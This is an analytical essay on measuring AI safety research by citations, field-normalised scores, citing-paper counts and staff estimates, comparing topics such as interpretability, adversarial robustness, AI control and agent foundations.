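The most cited works in CSET's older safety clusters have many uses outside safety. Toner and Acharya found that "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014), by Zeiler and Fergus, had more than twice as many citations as any other paper in the interpretability clusters. Convolutional networks are a design that suits images, and the paper introduced a way to see which image features each layer of a network responds to. It also used those pictures to build a network that classified images better than the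 leading one of the time. Researchers with no interest in interpretability can therefore cite it as an early, successful image classifier. Convolutional networks later spread through nearly all of computer vision, so the paper's citations would have grown even if interpretability research had not.

"A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration" (2009), by Argall and colleagues, ranks first by citations in the reward-learning clusters. Surveys are convenient to cite because one reference can stand for dozens of earlier papers. Toner and Acharya almost left out this survey's topic, learning from demonstrations. The works ranked second and third, from 2000 and 2004, are much closer to the safety problem. Both are on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers the goal behind it.

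Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is by far the most cited work in the cluster on AI risk. It is a popular book which forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Many AI researchers are sceptical of it, so some probably cite it to disagree. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), the fourth most cited, is best known for the observation that abstract reasoning is easy for computers while seeing and walking are hard. Toner and Acharya think many authors cite the book just to mention that paradox. A roboticist who does so adds to the citation count of a work on AI risk without writing about AI risk.

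Robustness is the exception, because its two leading papers introduced adversarial examples. The later one, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", had over 6,000 citations when the main cluster on the topic contained 4,406 papers. Even if every paper in that cluster cited it, about 1,600 citations came from outside it. Some of these would be from the two smaller robustness clusters and others from works missing from CSET's map. The rest may come from authors who needed a well-known example of how neural networks fail.

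In *What do citation counts measure?*, Bornmann and Daniel (2008) reviewed research on why authors cite other work and found that acknowledging an intellectual debt is only one reason. They considered the evidence weak because the studies differ widely in design and can hardly be replicated. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) updated the review with 41 studies published between 2006 and 2018.

Bornmann and Daniel nevertheless defend citation counts, pointing to evidence that authors' motives for citing are not so varied or random that citations stop being a reliable measure of impact. This defence is reasonable for comparisons between large groups of similar papers, because odd reasons for citing should affect both groups about equally. It works less well for the leading works in the safety clusters, because Zeiler and Fergus's paper gains from the popularity of image classifiers, an advantage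 that a theoretical paper on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) lacks. Bornmann and Daniel also defend citations only as a measure of impact, not of the work that went into a paper.

### Adjusting for age, growth and citing habits

Some of the differences between topics have nothing to do with anyone's reasons for citing a particular paper.

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which is one reason citation counts are a bad guide to where work is going on now. In adversarial machine learning, the number of American articles per year fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while India's rose by 395%. Yet American articles average 43.3 citations and Indian ones 11.7. India's work grew fastest, but more of its articles are recent, which puts it at a disadvantage in the average.

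When a field grows, its earlier papers get more citations. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers on a topic in one year, and each paper published the next year cites ten of them. If the next year also brings 1,000 papers, the earlier ones average ten citations. If it brings 3,000, they average 30, although nobody has put any more work into them. The size of a field alone doesn't raise the average, because a larger field also has more papers to cite. But size does raise the maximum, since a paper can't get 6,000 citations from a field of 500 papers.

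Citing habits also differ between fields. A field whose papers average 60 references produces three times as many citations per paper as one whose papers average 20. Some citations come from researchers citing their own work. If a researcher writes ten papers and each cites all the earlier ones, the papers have 45 citations, an average of 4.5 each, without any from other people. Self-citations reflect how much a researcher publishes more than how influential the work is. ETO's documentation doesn't mention removing them, so its averages probably include them.

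The usual correction is a *field-normalised score*:

field-normalised score = a paper's citations ÷ the average citations of papers from the same field and year

A score of 1 is average. Two imaginary papers show what the correction does:

| Paper | Citations | Average for the same field and year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, 2019 | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| AI control, 2024 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |

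The paper on AI control has a third as many citations as the robustness paper but a higher score. The scores depend on how the analyst defines the field. If AI papers from 2019 averaged 30 citations, the robustness paper scores 3.0 against AI as a whole and 1.5 against its own topic. Scoring each paper against its own topic also makes it impossible to compare topics, because every topic then has an average score of 1. To compare safety topics, an analyst has to score all of them against a wider field, such as AI.

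Dividing ETO's average for safety, 28, by its average for the wider field, 16, gives a crude version of this score, but combining six years can distort the comparison. Suppose that AI articles from 2019 average 30 citations and those from 2023 average 5, and that safety articles average exactly twice as many in both years. The field-normalised score for safety is 2. But if half of the AI articles and only a fifth of the safety articles are from 2019, the overall averages are 17.5 and 20, and safety appears to lead by just 14%.

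Safety articles are probably younger on average than AI articles in general, because their number has grown faster. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of American safety articles grew by 66% and the number of American AI articles by 35%. In China, the figures were 365% and 119%. Correcting for age would therefore widen safety's citation lead, but correcting for country would narrow it. ETO's published figures don't show which effect is larger.

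Normalising citation counts doesn't remove their skew. One paper with a score of 50 can raise the average of a whole topic, which is a reason to prefer percentiles, as ETO does when it rates clusters. Even a perfectly normalised score would measure influence rather than effort.

### Counting papers that cite a topic's core works

The best argument for using citations to measure activity is that someone had to write each citing paper. If 500 papers from the past year cite the founding work on a topic, those papers are themselves output. Counting each year's citing papers gives a more current picture than a lifetime total because it shows when interest falls as well as when it rises.

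Searching by citation can also find papers that describe the topic in unusual words, which a keyword search could miss, as long as they cite the right work. It can also cover topics too new to have formed a cluster on ETO's map, such as AI control. An analyst could look up everything that cites the 2023 paper "AI Control" without waiting for the next clustering.

A careful count would take four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

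1. Choose the core works. Suppose there are three, and that they received 900 citations last year.
2. Remove duplicates. Many papers cite two or three of the core works, so the 900 citations come from only 500 papers.
3. Read a random sample of the 500 to see how many are on the topic. If 60% are, that makes about 300 papers.
4. Make a separate list of papers known to be on the topic, and check how many cite at least one of the core works. If 75% do, the 300 papers are about three-quarters of the total, which comes to 400.

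In this example, the number of citations is more than twice the number of relevant papers. Skipping the third and fourth steps gives an accurate count only if the errors cancel out, and for some safety topics they clearly wouldn't. A count of papers citing Zeiler and Fergus would include a great deal of ordinary computer vision, and one based on *Mind Children* would include robotics.

The fourth step is the harder one for well-established topics. Once a method becomes standard, authors often use it without citing its source, or cite a recent textbook or software package instead. Citations to the founding papers of reinforcement learning from human feedback could easily level off in this way while work on the method continued to grow. Researchers also replace their core works. If papers on attacking language models stopped citing the 2014 and 2015 papers on adversarial examples and cited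 newer work on jailbreaks, a count based on the older papers would wrongly show the topic declining. The list of core works therefore needs regular updating, and each update makes it harder to compare years.

A topic may also have no core works that most of its papers cite. Research on reliability is spread across thousands of clusters on CSET's older map, and those papers may have few references in common. The method also misses forum posts without formal references and anything a company doesn't publish.

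When the method works, it measures output, so it is an alternative to counting papers by topic. Both are weak measures of effort, because one of the 400 papers may be a student's summer project and another the work of 60 people.

### Estimates of staff by topic

Counting people measures effort more directly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates their staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. It estimates 604 full-time equivalents in technical research at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

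Each technical organisation on the list has a single category, so staff can be totalled by topic. The totals below come from a version of the list that predates some small corrections. The paper counts come from the 2026 classification of papers at three machine learning conferences.

| Topic | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 657 | No total found |
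| Attacks on AI systems | 21 (listed as AI security) | 584 (adversarial robustness and red-teaming) | About 263,000 for US articles alone (adversarial machine learning, 2019–2024) |
| Evaluations | 100 | 55 (tests for dangerous capabilities) | No total found |
| AI control | 11 | 9 | No total found |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 27 | No total found |
| Policy and other non-technical work | About 500 | 26 (policy) | No total found |

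The order of the topics depends heavily on which column is used to rank them. Non-technical work has by far the most people but fewer papers than agent foundations, mainly because policy researchers seldom publish at machine learning conferences and advocates may not publish research at all. Evaluations have nearly as many staff as interpretability but a twelfth as many papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* suggests that much of the missing output appears outside the conferences counted. It has 69 entries under five kinds of evaluation for 2025 alone, more than the conference count has for all years, although its categories are wider and may list a paper twice.

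The figures within each row also aren't directly comparable. The figures for attacks would mean that 21 people wrote 28 conference papers each. Few safety papers at these conferences have a recorded link to a safety organisation, so most of the authors probably work somewhere the list doesn't cover, such as a university computer vision group. The citation figure for that row has an even broader scope. ETO's label for adversarial machine learning includes articles outside its label for AI safety, since Chinese organisations have 8,984 articles under the first and 6,772 under the second.

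Putting each organisation in one category also distorts the counts. All 40 of Anthropic's estimated technical safety staff count towards interpretability, although the company has teams working on several other safety topics, including control. Without them, the interpretability total would fall by a third, to 82. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adds nothing to that total because the company's 30 staff are in a miscellaneous category, which holds about a third of all technical staff. Nearly all of the 11 people counted under AI control are at Redwood Research, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists the UK's AI Security Institute and three large AI companies as working on control.

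The definition of safety work matters even more. The same review estimates that over 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output). That one topic would account for most of the 604 technical staff in the other estimate, which has only 82 people in its category for the safety of language models. The review counts the teams that train commercial models after the initial stage. It is unclear whether those people are doing safety research or product development, and the same problem arises when counting papers on learning from human feedback.

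### How far to trust the staff estimates

The staff numbers are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* bases them on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each organisation's published work, and describes the final figure as an intuitive guess. It lists 10 technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at UC Berkeley, but a member of the group put the number at about 18. Another reader noticed that successive versions of the estimate had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that the current one might be 50–100% too low, which would put the true number of technical staff between about 900 and 1,200.

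If estimates of an organisation's staff rely partly on its papers, they partly measure output, so a close match between estimated effort and output would prove little. The estimates are also likely to undercount teams that publish nothing. Paper counts miss these teams' effort too, so the staff estimates may fail where they would be most useful.

Even so, these errors are too small to explain the gap between the estimates and the paper counts. An earlier version put technical staff at about 300 in 2022, so the estimate roughly doubled in three years. The real growth was probably slower, because the later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed. Safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold over the same period, from 48 to 744. Staff at safety organisations can't have become that much more productive. Most of the increase must have come from other researchers,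 or from work that researchers would once have published elsewhere.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, shows the reverse problem. In a separate classification of papers from ten conferences, Silva found that the topic fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of papers may not have fallen, because 17.6% could be 6 papers out of 34, and a steady handful each year would become a tiny share as the rest of the field grew. The staff list is better evidence of a real decline. It records that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had an estimated ten people on agent foundations, ended its technical research in 2024, leaving eight people at three small groups. Many people who work on the topic publish on forums, so neither conference papers nor citations would have shown the loss clearly.

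The shares are closer for interpretability, which has about 20% of the technical staff, 28% of the safety papers at the three conferences and 32.5% of Silva's safety papers from 2025, though Silva's category is slightly wider. The agreement is encouraging, but moving Anthropic's staff to another category would reduce the staff share to about 14%.

Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, is one of the few topics for which a single source counts both people and papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it full-time and lists 18 pieces of work from that year, or between 0.4 and 1.8 per person. An estimate of effort based on the number of papers could therefore be wrong by a factor of five, even if everyone agreed on what the topic includes.

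Funding would be another measure of effort, and a better one for some topics, since experiments on large models can cost more than the researchers' salaries. But a search found no breakdown of funding by safety topic. The review lists the funders of unlearning, including the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation and several companies, but gives no amounts. Companies' accounts don't help much. Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but that total isn't divided between safety and other research, and the review notes that it leaves out most of the company's costs, such as the computing power for its Gemini models.
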